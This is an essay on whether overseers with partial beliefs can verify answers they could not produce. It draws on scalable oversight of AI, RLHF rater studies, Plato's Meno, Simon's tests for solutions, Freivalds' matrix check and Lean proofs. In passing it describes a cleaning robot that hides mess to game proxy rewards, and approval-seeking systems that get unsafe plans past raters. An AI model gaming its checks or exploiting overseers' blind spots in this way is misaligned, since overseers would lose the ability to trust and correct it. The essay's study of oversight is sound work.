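# Can overseers with partial beliefs verify answers beyond their own competence?

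## Verifying an answer one could not have produced

People often have to accept or reject an answer that they could not have worked out themselves. Patients do this with diagnoses, courts with engineers' testimony, and a growing number of people with the output of AI systems. The overseer is the person or weaker AI system that must decide whether to accept the answer, and the answerer is the more capable party that supplies it. The overseer's knowledge of the subject is usually incomplete and imprecise. The question is when it is enough to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

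At the end of September 2026, Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, announced that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had deciphered a letter from 1809. Napoleon had ordered his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send it to General Auguste de Marmont, whose troops were cut off in Dalmatia. Church gave the model one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model sorted about 1,300 hand-drawn marks into 155 signs, several of which could stand for the same letter. The model linked the letter to a partial key catalogued by the historian Daniel Tant, which covered 33 letter values, and worked out most of the rest. Church told AFP that he needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits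 Times, 2026).

He could still check the result. In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, he says he did not believe the solution at first, but calls it "mechanically testable" because a wrong key has practically no chance of yielding coherent text that also fits the history. A key gives each sign the same meaning wherever it occurs, so a badly wrong key turns the letter into gibberish. Someone who could never have found the key can therefore check it by seeing whether it produces a report on the positions of armies.

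Producing an answer, verifying it and deferring to a source are three different activities. The model produced the answer. Church verified it, which means he decided whether a given answer was correct. He also asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to look it over. A newspaper reader who believes the story because Tomokiyo now lists the cipher as solved is deferring, which means accepting a source's word without judging the answer.

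Church's test leaves five signs ambiguous because each occurs only once. The key could be wrong about one of them and the letter could still read perfectly well, so coherence is much better evidence for the key as a whole than for its rarest entries. Many answers can't be tested this way at all. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to determine, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has violated. A wrong list of violations can read as smoothly as a right one, so an overseer who cannot redo the work has to rely on existing beliefs about the law and the company.

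### Partial beliefs and their errors

The overseer's beliefs will be partial in two ways. They will have gaps, since an overseer may know competition law but nothing about environmental law. They may also be only roughly accurate. For example, the overseer may know that firms must report large mergers but have the threshold somewhat wrong. This inaccuracy does limited damage, because an overseer whose threshold is ten per cent off will misjudge only mergers close to it.

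Philosophers also use "partial belief" to mean a degree of confidence, such as being 70 per cent sure it will rain. The term does not have that sense here. Confidence is separate from accuracy, since a person can be completely confident of something only roughly true, or hesitant about something exactly right.

The harm an inaccurate belief does depends a good deal on the pattern of the errors it causes. Suppose sixteen people time the same sprint by hand, some pressing the stopwatch a little early and others a little late. Random errors like these vary from one judgement to the next and tend to cancel, so the average of the sixteen timings is typically about a quarter as far from the truth as a single timing. A systematic error recurs in the same direction. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, the average of sixteen readings will still be two kilos too high.

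Overseers make both random and systematic errors. A tired reader who misses a damaging email on page 140 might well catch it on another day, and a second reader helps. A reader who believes that only written contracts bind will misjudge oral agreements wherever the records mention them, and so will every colleague who shares the belief. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error in human judges. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds effects that psychologists have studied for decades. One is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In another, people switch their preference between two options when an irrelevant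 third appears.

Even experts can accept a wrong answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel. Polling more physicists would not have corrected the error, since they shared it. The field gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

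### How much an acceptance is worth

Two numbers describe how well an overseer tells correct answers from wrong ones. The true-acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that he or she accepts. Bayes' theorem connects them with the thing one wants to know:

**odds that an accepted answer is correct = prior odds × (true-acceptance rate ÷ false-acceptance rate)**

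The prior odds are the odds that the answer was correct before the overseer looked at it. If an answerer is right 30 per cent of the time, the prior odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. If the overseer accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the ratio of the acceptance rates is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 3.86 that an accepted answer is correct, or a probability of about 0.79. Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. The overseer accepts 270 of the correct ones and 70 of the wrong ones, so 270 of the 340 accepted answers, or 79 per cent, are correct.

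The formula does not include the overseer's ability to produce an answer. Someone who could not answer any of the 1,000 questions can still have rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and 79 per cent of the answers they accept will then be correct. The formula does not show that such a person could exist, and Plato raised a doubt about this when he asked how someone who does not know a thing would recognise it on finding it.

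For a given source, the reliability of accepted answers depends only on the ratio between the rates at which the overseer accepts correct and incorrect answers. An overseer with rates of 0.45 and 0.05 accepts half as many answers as one with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, but the accepted answers are equally reliable. If the two rates are equal, acceptance carries no information, and the probability that an accepted answer is correct stays at 0.3, whether the overseer tosses a coin or approves everything. Approving everything is pure deference, where both rates equal one and trust rests entirely on the prior odds, meaning how often the source is right.

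Changes in the false-acceptance rate usually have more effect on the probability that an accepted answer is correct than changes in the true-acceptance rate. In the example, raising the true-acceptance rate from 0.9 to 1 increases that probability only from 0.79 to 0.81. Cutting the false-acceptance rate from 0.1 to 0.01 increases it to 0.97, while raising the rate to 0.3 reduces the probability to 0.56. This is why Church's test was so strong. Suppose that he had initially given the model's solution only a 5 per cent chance of being correct, and that a wrong key had one chance in a thousand of producing a readable, historically plausible letter. With a true-acceptance rate of 0.9, the probability after a pass would be about 0.98.

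*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two causes of false acceptance. The check may let a false claim pass even when the human carries it out correctly, or the human may carry it out incorrectly. If the first happens at most 2 per cent of the time and the second at most 8 per cent, the check's false-acceptance rate is at most 10 per cent. The distinction matters because a more sophisticated check does not help an overseer who makes mistakes in carrying it out.

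Researchers can measure the rates for real overseers only on questions whose answers somebody else already knows. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did so with 416 paid raters and 3,957 items, taking the most common answer among three raters as a committee's verdict. The committees were right on 62.5 per cent of all items. On one set, which consisted of detailed but unsafe plans by AI agents, they were right on 89.7 per cent, a false-acceptance rate of about 10 per cent. Raters who had help from an AI system did worse on these plans. Their committees accepted about 19 per cent of the unsafe plans when the system offered three candidate answers with short reasons, and about 15 per cent when it split the task into smaller parts and filled in most of them.

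The helped raters also recognised more of the safe plans, but in the first case this probably does not offset the increase in false acceptances. False acceptances rose from 10.3 to 18.8 per cent, so by the formula the true-acceptance rate would have to be 1.8 times as high to compensate, which is impossible if it was already above 55 per cent. Shi and colleagues warn that their records do not establish that raters were randomly assigned to the different forms of help, so some of the difference may be due to the raters themselves.

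Both rates depend on the source of the answers as well as on the overseer. The 10 per cent above applies to those raters judging those unsafe plans. The same raters might do far worse on plans from another source, especially a system rewarded in training for winning their approval.

### Human verdicts in the training of AI systems

Developers train AI systems on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the main system learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and typically chose between them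 within five seconds. The reward model scored each clip and used the difference between two scores to predict how likely a person was to prefer one clip to the other, much as a difference in Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can "recognize" the behaviour they want without being able to demonstrate it. A robot's backflip is one example, since few people could control the robot's joints through one but anyone can see whether it lands. When raters compared two clips, the method assumed a 10 per cent chance that they answered at random. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so the implied error rate was about 5 per cent even on the clearest pairs. The method had no term for raters who err in the same direction every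 time. A reward model trained on such raters cannot separate their errors from their preferences, so it learns both.

On harder tasks, even recognizing a correct answer becomes difficult. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell, just by reading it, whether or how it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer reliably judge the work of a stronger AI system. Most try to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make, for instance by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers.

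"Scalable oversight" had a narrower meaning at first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced the term with the example of a robot that cleans offices. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can do well on these by hiding the mess. The user is competent to judge the office but lacks the time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Its example is a group of people without medical training who try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, and who are not allowed to consult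 clinicians or the medical literature.

More time would solve the office problem but might do little for the medical one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, but treats it as a fundamental problem that people judge difficult work badly even with perfect information and extended time. Remedies for the fundamental problem remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

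Human verdicts can also go wrong for reasons other than lack of competence. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026), whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, and they are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The fifth bottleneck is "expertise-limited verification", in which an overseer has the time and good will to check an answer but does not know enough to do it.

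## Plato's problem of recognition and the reply from roughly accurate beliefs

The doubt appears in Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue of about 385 BC. Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates replies that he does not even know what virtue is, and asks Meno to define it. Meno tries three times, and Socrates refutes him each time. When Socrates suggests that they look for the definition together, Meno asks how Socrates will look for a thing when he does not know what it is, and which of the many things he does not know he will search for. Even if Socrates finds it, Meno asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924).

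Socrates turns these questions into a dilemma. People cannot inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for. Everyone either knows a given thing or does not, so it seems that nobody can inquire into anything.

Gail Fine, a scholar of ancient philosophy, finds two objections in Meno's questions. The Targeting Objection is that people who do not know what a thing is have nothing to aim at when they look for it. The Recognition Objection is that they could not tell that they had found it. For example, a visitor who knows nothing about where a friend lives does not know which street to start in, and could walk past the right door without realising it.

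An overseer mostly faces the Recognition Objection, because the answerer has already done the searching. Church knew that he wanted the plain text of Napoleon's letter, but he had difficulty telling whether he had found it. The half of the dilemma about people who already know the answer doesn't hinder an overseer. A teacher with the answer key has no reason to inquire into the answers, but can mark them easily.

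### Between knowledge and a blank

Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates says that a true belief becomes knowledge when someone ties it down by working out why it is true. By this standard, a pupil who has memorised Pythagoras's theorem but cannot explain why it holds has only a true belief. Most people know very little in this sense, but they have beliefs about almost everything.

Fine's reply to the dilemma depends on this gap. As she told Marshall in *All you wanted to know about Plato on Meno's paradox*, if "not knowing" means being in a "cognitive blank", without any relevant beliefs, then people who do not know cannot inquire. But knowing and not knowing are then not the only options, since people can also have true beliefs or partial knowledge. If "not knowing" instead covers everyone who falls short of knowledge, the options are exhaustive, but people who do not know can still inquire.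 Meno and Socrates, for example, believe that virtue is good and beneficial and that certain people have it, and they can use these beliefs to look for what virtue is. In *Inquiry in the Meno* (2022), Fine concludes that the argument as Socrates understands it is valid but unsound, because one of its premises is false.

Fine also uses a distinction she credits to Lesley Brown. On a "matching" view, people who inquire into something must already know that very thing. On a "stepping-stone" view, they must know something else that is suitably related to it. Fine thinks Plato requires no knowledge in this life. She finds it reasonable that inquirers need true beliefs as stepping stones, but suggests that even this may be too strict and that "roughly-accurate beliefs" may be enough.

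If overseers needed a matching belief to verify an answer, they could verify only answers they already had. Stepping stones would let them use beliefs about one thing to judge a claim about another. Epicurus seems to have had a similar use in mind for preconceptions, the basic concepts that people must grasp before they inquire. He wanted people to judge matters of belief and inquiry by reference to them, which sounds more like an answer to the Recognition Objection than to the Targeting Objection. In the twentieth century, Michael Polanyi replied to Plato's problem by appealing to tacit knowledge, and Herbert Simon by appealing to tests for a solution, but Fine takes her reply from a geometry lesson in the dialogue itself.

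### The geometry lesson

Plato has Socrates call over one of Meno's slaves, a boy whom nobody has taught geometry. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides in the sand. The boy agrees that a square has four equal sides. He works out that this one has an area of four square feet, so a square twice as large would have eight. Socrates asks how long the larger square's sides would be. "Clearly, Socrates, double," the boy answers, meaning four feet.

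Socrates draws the square with four-foot sides, and the boy sees that it contains four squares the size of the original. He believes that four times as much is not double and that four fours are sixteen. These beliefs rule out his answer of four feet, although none of them is about the side of the eight-foot square.

In Plato's next exchange, the boy agrees that eight is double four and half of sixteen, so the side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. He guesses three. This time multiplication is enough to show that he is wrong, because three times three is nine and the square should have an area of eight square feet. Socrates asks him to try again, and he admits that he does not know.

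More guesses of this kind would not have led the boy to the answer, because the side is √8 feet, about 2.83, and no fraction equals that exactly. A side of 2.8 feet gives an area of 7.84 and a side of 2.83 feet gives 8.0089, so he could have kept proposing and refuting fractions forever. Socrates perhaps allows for this when he says that the boy may point to the line if he would rather not calculate its length.

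Socrates then adds three squares to the original to make a block of four. He draws a diagonal across each one so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The boy agrees that each diagonal cuts its square in half. When Socrates asks how large the tilted square is, the boy says he does not understand, so Socrates gets him to count the halves. The tilted square contains four halves and the original contains two, so the tilted square has twice the area, which is eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original.

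The boy has used his beliefs about counting, multiplying and halving to reject two wrong answers and accept a right one that he could not find himself. Plato does not credit him with knowledge. Socrates compares the boy's new opinions to a dream, and says the boy would need to answer the same questions repeatedly, in various forms, to understand the matter as exactly as anyone. If this is right, people can recognise a correct answer before they know, in Plato's sense, that it is correct.

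### The boy as an overseer

The lesson is encouraging, but the boy would have made a poor overseer at the start. If someone had told him that the side was four feet, he would have accepted it at once. He already had the beliefs that refute this answer, since he could count to four and knew that four times is not double, but he had not applied them. Socrates remarks that the boy would have told many people, many times, that the double square has a double side. Meno agrees that the boy would never have looked into something he thought he knew. Fine's condition is that people have relevant true beliefs and rely on them, and at first the boy met only the first part.

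The boy also relied on a false belief, that doubling the side of a square doubles its area. An overseer who kept this belief would expect a side of four feet and reject the correct answer, the diagonal, because it is shorter. The boy gave up the belief when it conflicted with his counting. Plato does not explain why the boy didn't keep it and decide that he had miscounted. Presumably he trusted the four squares he could see in the sand more than a rule he had only assumed. Overseers might well keep a false belief in a subject where they cannot check it so directly.

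Another difficulty is that Socrates chose the questions. He insists that he only asks and does not teach, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* calls the questions leading and notes that he eventually shows the boy the answer in the form of a question. This weakens his case that the boy learned without a teacher. It matters less for verification, where the overseer expects someone else to supply the answer. For an overseer, it matters more whether the boy checked the answer or just agreed with it.

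The encyclopedia's defence is that Socrates helps the boy see how the answer follows from true beliefs he already has. The boy's replies partly support this. From Socrates' question about the diagonals onward, the boy replies eleven times. In five replies he merely agrees, in one he says he does not understand, and in the other five he gives a number or points to a line, which he could not have done just by agreeing.

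Still, the boy could check the steps only after Socrates had found them. Socrates knew the answer, so he knew which of the boy's beliefs to call on and in what order. A questioner who did not know it might never have thought of cutting the squares in half. Socrates also meant well, which overseers cannot assume of an answerer that gains from their approval. If he had stopped his questions once the boy agreed that the side was between two and four feet, and had proposed three, the boy might easily have accepted it.

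### Was this Plato's answer?

Some reviewers of Fine's book doubt that Plato meant to answer Meno in this way. They find it odd that a puzzle which troubled some of the best minds of antiquity could be solved just by observing that people have true beliefs. Meno seems to know this already, since later in the dialogue he wonders why people prize knowledge above correct belief. Greek poets had contrasted the two long before Plato. If Meno never confused lacking knowledge with having no beliefs at all, his worry must have been about something else.

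Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that the worry is about definitions. Socrates says early on that he does not know "at all" what virtue is, although he plainly has thoughts about it. According to Ebrey, "not knowing at all" here means being unable to give a definition, and Socrates sets strict rules for definitions. A definition must pick out a single thing that makes all the virtues virtues. Until people know the definition, they cannot know what virtue is like, such as whether it can be taught, or know its parts, such as justice. These rules leave Meno without the knowledge he might have used to recognise the right definition.

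Ebrey compares this with looking for lost keys. People who have lost their keys know what keys are, so they recognise them when they find them. Someone who knows only that they are looking for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" could pick it up without realising. Ebrey thinks geometric proofs are like keys, since people looking for one know what result it has to establish and how proofs in geometry work. If so, the boy had a comparatively easy task, because he never had to ask what would count as a square of eight square feet.

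Definitions are harder because the overseer has to recognise an explanation. Ebrey supposes, for the sake of argument, that virtue is knowledge, and imagines someone who correctly believes that a man called Jeff has both virtue and knowledge. These beliefs do not show that virtue is knowledge, because Jeff might just happen to have both. The belief that Jeff is virtuous *because* he has knowledge would help, but it is a true belief together with its explanation, which seems to be knowledge already by Plato's definition. Ebrey concludes that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find a belief that identifies the right explanation but falls short of knowledge.

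This is a good argument against Fine if the task is to confirm a definition. Ordinary beliefs can still rule out wrong definitions, as Socrates shows in the same dialogue. When Meno defines virtue as the ability to rule over others, Socrates gets him to agree that the definition must also cover the virtue of children and slaves, and that it must exclude unjust rule. They can both see that the definition fails without knowing what virtue is. Such beliefs lower an overseer's false-acceptance rate, but a definition can fit every case and still not explain any of them, so some wrong answers will get through. Similarly, a patient can reject a diagnosis that conflicts with the symptoms, but can't use the symptoms they have noticed to decide between two diagnoses that fit them all.

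When Meno asks what is wrong with the argument, Socrates replies with the theory of recollection and does not mention true belief. He cites priests and priestesses who hold that the soul is immortal, and says it learned everything in earlier lives, so what people call learning is really recollection. Fine gives this theory a supporting role. On her reading, true beliefs make inquiry possible, and people make progress only because they had knowledge in a previous life, though they keep none of it at birth. Ebrey objects that Socrates presents recollection as the solution and never says that true belief solves the problem. Plutarch already thought that only Plato had a satisfactory reply, because only Plato had this theory.

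Dominic Scott, in his book *Plato's Meno*, relies on recollection more heavily than Fine does. As Ebrey describes Scott's reading, people search with some initial description of what they want. They can know that it has led them to the right thing only if they already know that the description is correct, and recollection supplies that knowledge. Ebrey replies that the difficulty returns, because searchers cannot tell whether unconscious knowledge or a mere belief is guiding them. Panagiotis Dimas proposes that recollection comes with a recognisable feeling, "a sort of 'aha!' moment". Ebrey doubts this because Socrates never draws attention to such a feeling. Ebrey suggests instead that people recognise what they were looking for by recollecting it, as when a picture reminds you of someone you had forgotten.

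Readers who reject earlier lives still need a reason to expect an overseer's beliefs to be true where it matters. There may be one for simple mathematics, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that some philosophers and psychologists regard basic mathematical concepts as innate, partly as a result of evolution. But beliefs about competition law aren't innate. Overseers get them from training and experience, which can mislead a whole profession in the same direction. Scott's worry is then practical, because a false belief can feel just like a true one to the person who has it. For example, the boy said "clearly" when he gave his first wrong answer and "certainly" when he accepted the right one.

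### The road to Larissa

Late in the dialogue Socrates describes a man who has never been to Larissa, a town in Thessaly, but has a correct opinion about which road leads there. He will guide others just as well as someone who knows the way. Meno suggests that the man who knows will always be right, while the man with the correct opinion will be right only sometimes. Socrates points out that the second man will be right for as long as he keeps his correct opinion.

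True opinions are easy to lose, however. Socrates compares them to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. People tie down an opinion by working out why it is true, which turns it into knowledge and makes it stable.

An overseer with a true belief can therefore give the same verdict as one with knowledge. The man who has the right opinion about the road can reject a guide who sets off in the wrong direction. But if the guide argues and sounds sure, the man may give way, because he can only repeat what he believes, while someone who has travelled the road can describe what lies along it. Overseers are especially vulnerable to this because the answerer usually knows more than they do and may well argue better.

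### Which beliefs, and how accurate

Fine's main claim is that true beliefs are enough for inquiry. But inquiry requires less accurate beliefs than recognition does, because an inquirer can start with a rough belief and improve it along the way. The boy's belief that the side was between two and four feet helped him inquire by narrowing his search. It was too weak to test answers, since the wrong answer of three feet also fits it. An overseer who accepts an answer usually stops there, so any mistake in the belief used to test it goes uncorrected.

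The accuracy an overseer needs depends on how close the wrong answers come to the right one. Suppose that the boy could not multiply and had to judge areas by eye, with an error of up to a fraction *e* in either direction. A true eight-foot square might then look as large as 8(1 + *e*), so he must accept anything up to that size if he wants to be sure of accepting the right answer. A larger square, with area *A*, might look as small as *A*(1 − *e*). He can be sure of rejecting it only if

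***A*(1 − *e*) > 8(1 + *e*)**

For the sixteen-foot square, this is true whenever *e* is less than one third. For the nine-foot square, *e* has to be less than 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A boy who could judge areas to within 10 per cent would always catch his first mistake, but might miss the second. What counts as "roughly accurate" for an overseer therefore depends on which wrong answer they need to reject.

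Fine requires the beliefs to be relevant, but this does not specify which ones must be accurate. The boy could have been wrong about most things, including most of geometry, and still have judged the diagonal correctly, yet one false belief about doubling made him confidently wrong. Which beliefs are relevant also depends on the answer. He needed multiplication to reject three feet, but to accept the diagonal he needed a belief about halves, which he had not used until Socrates drew the line. Overseers who do not know a subject may be unable to tell in advance which of their beliefs an answer will depend on, or whether those beliefs are mistaken.

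## Tests for a correct answer that do not require knowing it

The boy was applying a test when he multiplied three by three and got nine. He could use it on any length that Socrates gave him as a number, although he could not have found the right length himself. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers of science returned to Meno's question of how anyone recognises a solution, and one of their answers was that people can have such a test without having the solution.

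Michael Polanyi explained recognition by tacit knowledge, which people are aware of having but cannot make explicit. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (Bradie, 1974) quotes his version of Meno's dilemma, the first half of which is that people who know what they are looking for have no problem to solve. Since scientists do solve problems, Polanyi concluded that they must have some inkling of the solution that they cannot put into words. In a passage reproduced by Mars Hill Audio, he describes a "gradient of deepening coherence" that guides scientists and eventually lets them stop and claim a discovery.

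Bradie replied that the paradox can be answered without tacit knowledge, and gave a counterexample to its first half. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed but thought Bradie had not explained why the example worked. Simon set out general conditions under which people know what they are looking for and still have a problem.

### Describing a solution without having it

Suppose someone wants a whole number, other than 1 and 8,051, that divides 8,051 exactly. They can completely describe what they are looking for, but most people would need a while to find it. If somebody suggests 83, they can divide 8,051 by 83, get exactly 97, and stop looking.

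Simon argued that people know what they are looking for if they can test candidates, and that they can do this without having a way to find one. He had already made the argument less formally in the 1960s, using the difference between a blueprint and a recipe. "All points at the same distance from a given point" is a blueprint of a circle, and anyone with a ruler can use it to check a curve. "Fix one arm of a compass and rotate the other" is a recipe for drawing one. Posing a problem means giving the blueprint, and solving it means finding a recipe whose result fits. Someone who has only the blueprint can therefore recognise a correct result, even if the recipe is new to them. Simon concluded that nobody needs Plato's theory of recollection to explain this.

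A person with a test still needs some correct beliefs. They must have the right description of the answer they want, since someone who has miscopied 8,057 as 8,051 will accept 83 as a factor even if their arithmetic is correct. They must also know that division shows whether a number is a factor, and be able to divide. They do not need beliefs about how to find factors or whether the person who suggested 83 is trustworthy.

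This refutes Polanyi's dilemma, but he meant his notion of coherence for a harder situation, in which scientists sense they are close to a discovery before anyone can say what it would look like. A feeling of growing coherence may well be a good guide to where to search. But it is a much weaker reason to accept an answer than a check by division, because a wrong theory can produce the same feeling. The aether theory, for example, fitted the other beliefs of nineteenth-century physicists very well.

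In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) lists the conditions a problem should meet to count as well structured. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Another is that applying the criterion takes a practical amount of computation. Chess meets the first condition only in principle. The best move is well defined, but no player can work through every continuation, so chess programs maximise an approximate score and may still lose.

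Designing a house does not meet the first condition even in principle, because the architect starts with no definite criterion. Drawings and models help predict how the building will turn out, but they miss a good deal. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and that nobody predicted how New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building. He also argues that well-structured problems hardly ever occur naturally. People make them by formalising messy ones, and a test applies only to the formalised version.

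### Finding and checking in computing

In computer science, the class NP formally describes problems whose solutions are easy to check. It consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

Timetabling is an example. A university wants to know whether it can fit 100 exams into ten time slots without any student having two exams at once. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the exams to slots, far too many to try. But a clerk can check a proposed timetable by going through the 4,950 pairs of exams and making sure that no two exams in the same slot share a student. The clerk needs to know who is taking which exam and what counts as a clash.

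Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly by any method, which would make finding a solution fundamentally harder than checking one. Nobody has proved this, and on 3 December 2026 *Quanta Magazine* described the question, known as P versus NP, as still open.

The definition of NP guarantees short, checkable evidence only for "yes" answers. If an AI system reports that no timetable exists, the clerk may have nothing to check, and nobody knows a kind of short evidence that would work for every such case. Overseers often face the same problem. A security hole in a program is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but confirming that there are none requires ruling out everything an attacker might try. Interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the answerer, can verify some claims of this kind, and debate between AI systems is based on the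 same idea.

Checking an answer can also take less work than finding it when finding it is fairly easy. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) without multiplying them. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an answerer instead claims that the product is *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), whose last entry is wrong.

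The overseer picks a random column *r* made up of zeros and ones. To multiply a matrix by a column, one multiplies the numbers in each row by the corresponding numbers in the column and adds up the results. The overseer computes *Br*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *Cr*. If *C* is correct the two must agree, because *A*(*Br*) always equals (*AB*)*r*. With two-by-two matrices there are four possible columns:

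| Column *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

Two of the four columns expose the error, so one check misses it half the time. For matrices of any size, one check misses an error at most half the time. If the claimed product has a wrong entry in its seventh column, for example, switching the seventh number of any *r* between zero and one changes the mismatch in that entry's row, so the mismatch cannot be zero both before and after the switch. All the possible columns fall into pairs that differ only in their seventh number, and at least one column in each pair exposes the error.

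For big matrices, checking a product takes far less arithmetic than computing it. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, 1,000 for each of a million entries. One check takes about three million, because the overseer multiplies a matrix by a column three times and each time takes a million multiplications. Twenty checks, each with a fresh random column, take about 60 million. A correct product always passes, and the probability that a wrong one passes all twenty is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. If the answerer is right only 30 per cent of the time, Bayes' theorem gives odds of more than 449,000 to one that a product which passes all twenty checks is correct.

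The overseer must be able to multiply, add and choose at random, and must hide the choice from the answerer. An overseer who always used the column (1, 1) would accept a top row of (20, 21) in place of (19, 22), because the errors of +1 and −1 cancel. Repeating the check would not help, because an overseer who wrongly believes that one column is as good as another would use (1, 1) again.

### Computer-checked proofs

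Proof assistants have extended this kind of checking to much of mathematics. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Simon gave a mechanical proof checker as his example of a definite criterion in 1973, and *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists proofs in Lean among the tasks where checking an answer takes much less work than producing one. A person who relies on the kernel does not need to be able to follow the proof.

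They do have to know what it proves. Two results from 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, show how much can depend on this. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

**∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0**

Here *u* is the velocity of the fluid, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* an outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force is allowed. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that on 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without an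 outside force, also in a form that a computer can check.

The two statements differ only in whether the force *f* can be nonzero. The November theorem, which covers the case where *f* is zero, implies that blow-up can happen when smooth forces are allowed, because zero is a smooth force. The September theorem allows other forces, so it does not imply the November one. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, accepts blow-up under a smooth force as a solution. But in October there was still no answer to whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. A reader who trusted Lean completely could still have wrongly concluded that the September proof answered this question, unless they knew what *f* stood for and noticed it in the statement.

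A smaller slip in the statement could have made the theorem worthless. If it had required the force *f* to be smooth only before the moment of blow-up, one could substitute almost any flow whose speed becomes infinite into the equation and define *f* as whatever makes the two sides balance. The force would generally become infinite along with the speed, and the proof would be easy. Lean would accept it, because every step would be correct.

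Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary ones. In Lean, dividing 1 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A reader who doesn't know these conventions may take a formula to mean what it would mean in a textbook.

Misreading a statement can also lead an overseer to reject a correct result. GeekRadar reported in December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with the main result proved in Lean. The new result is about four-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly, while the theorem Grigori Perelman proved about twenty years earlier is about three-dimensional spaces. Someone who vaguely remembers that Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture might confuse the two and conclude that there has been a mistake.

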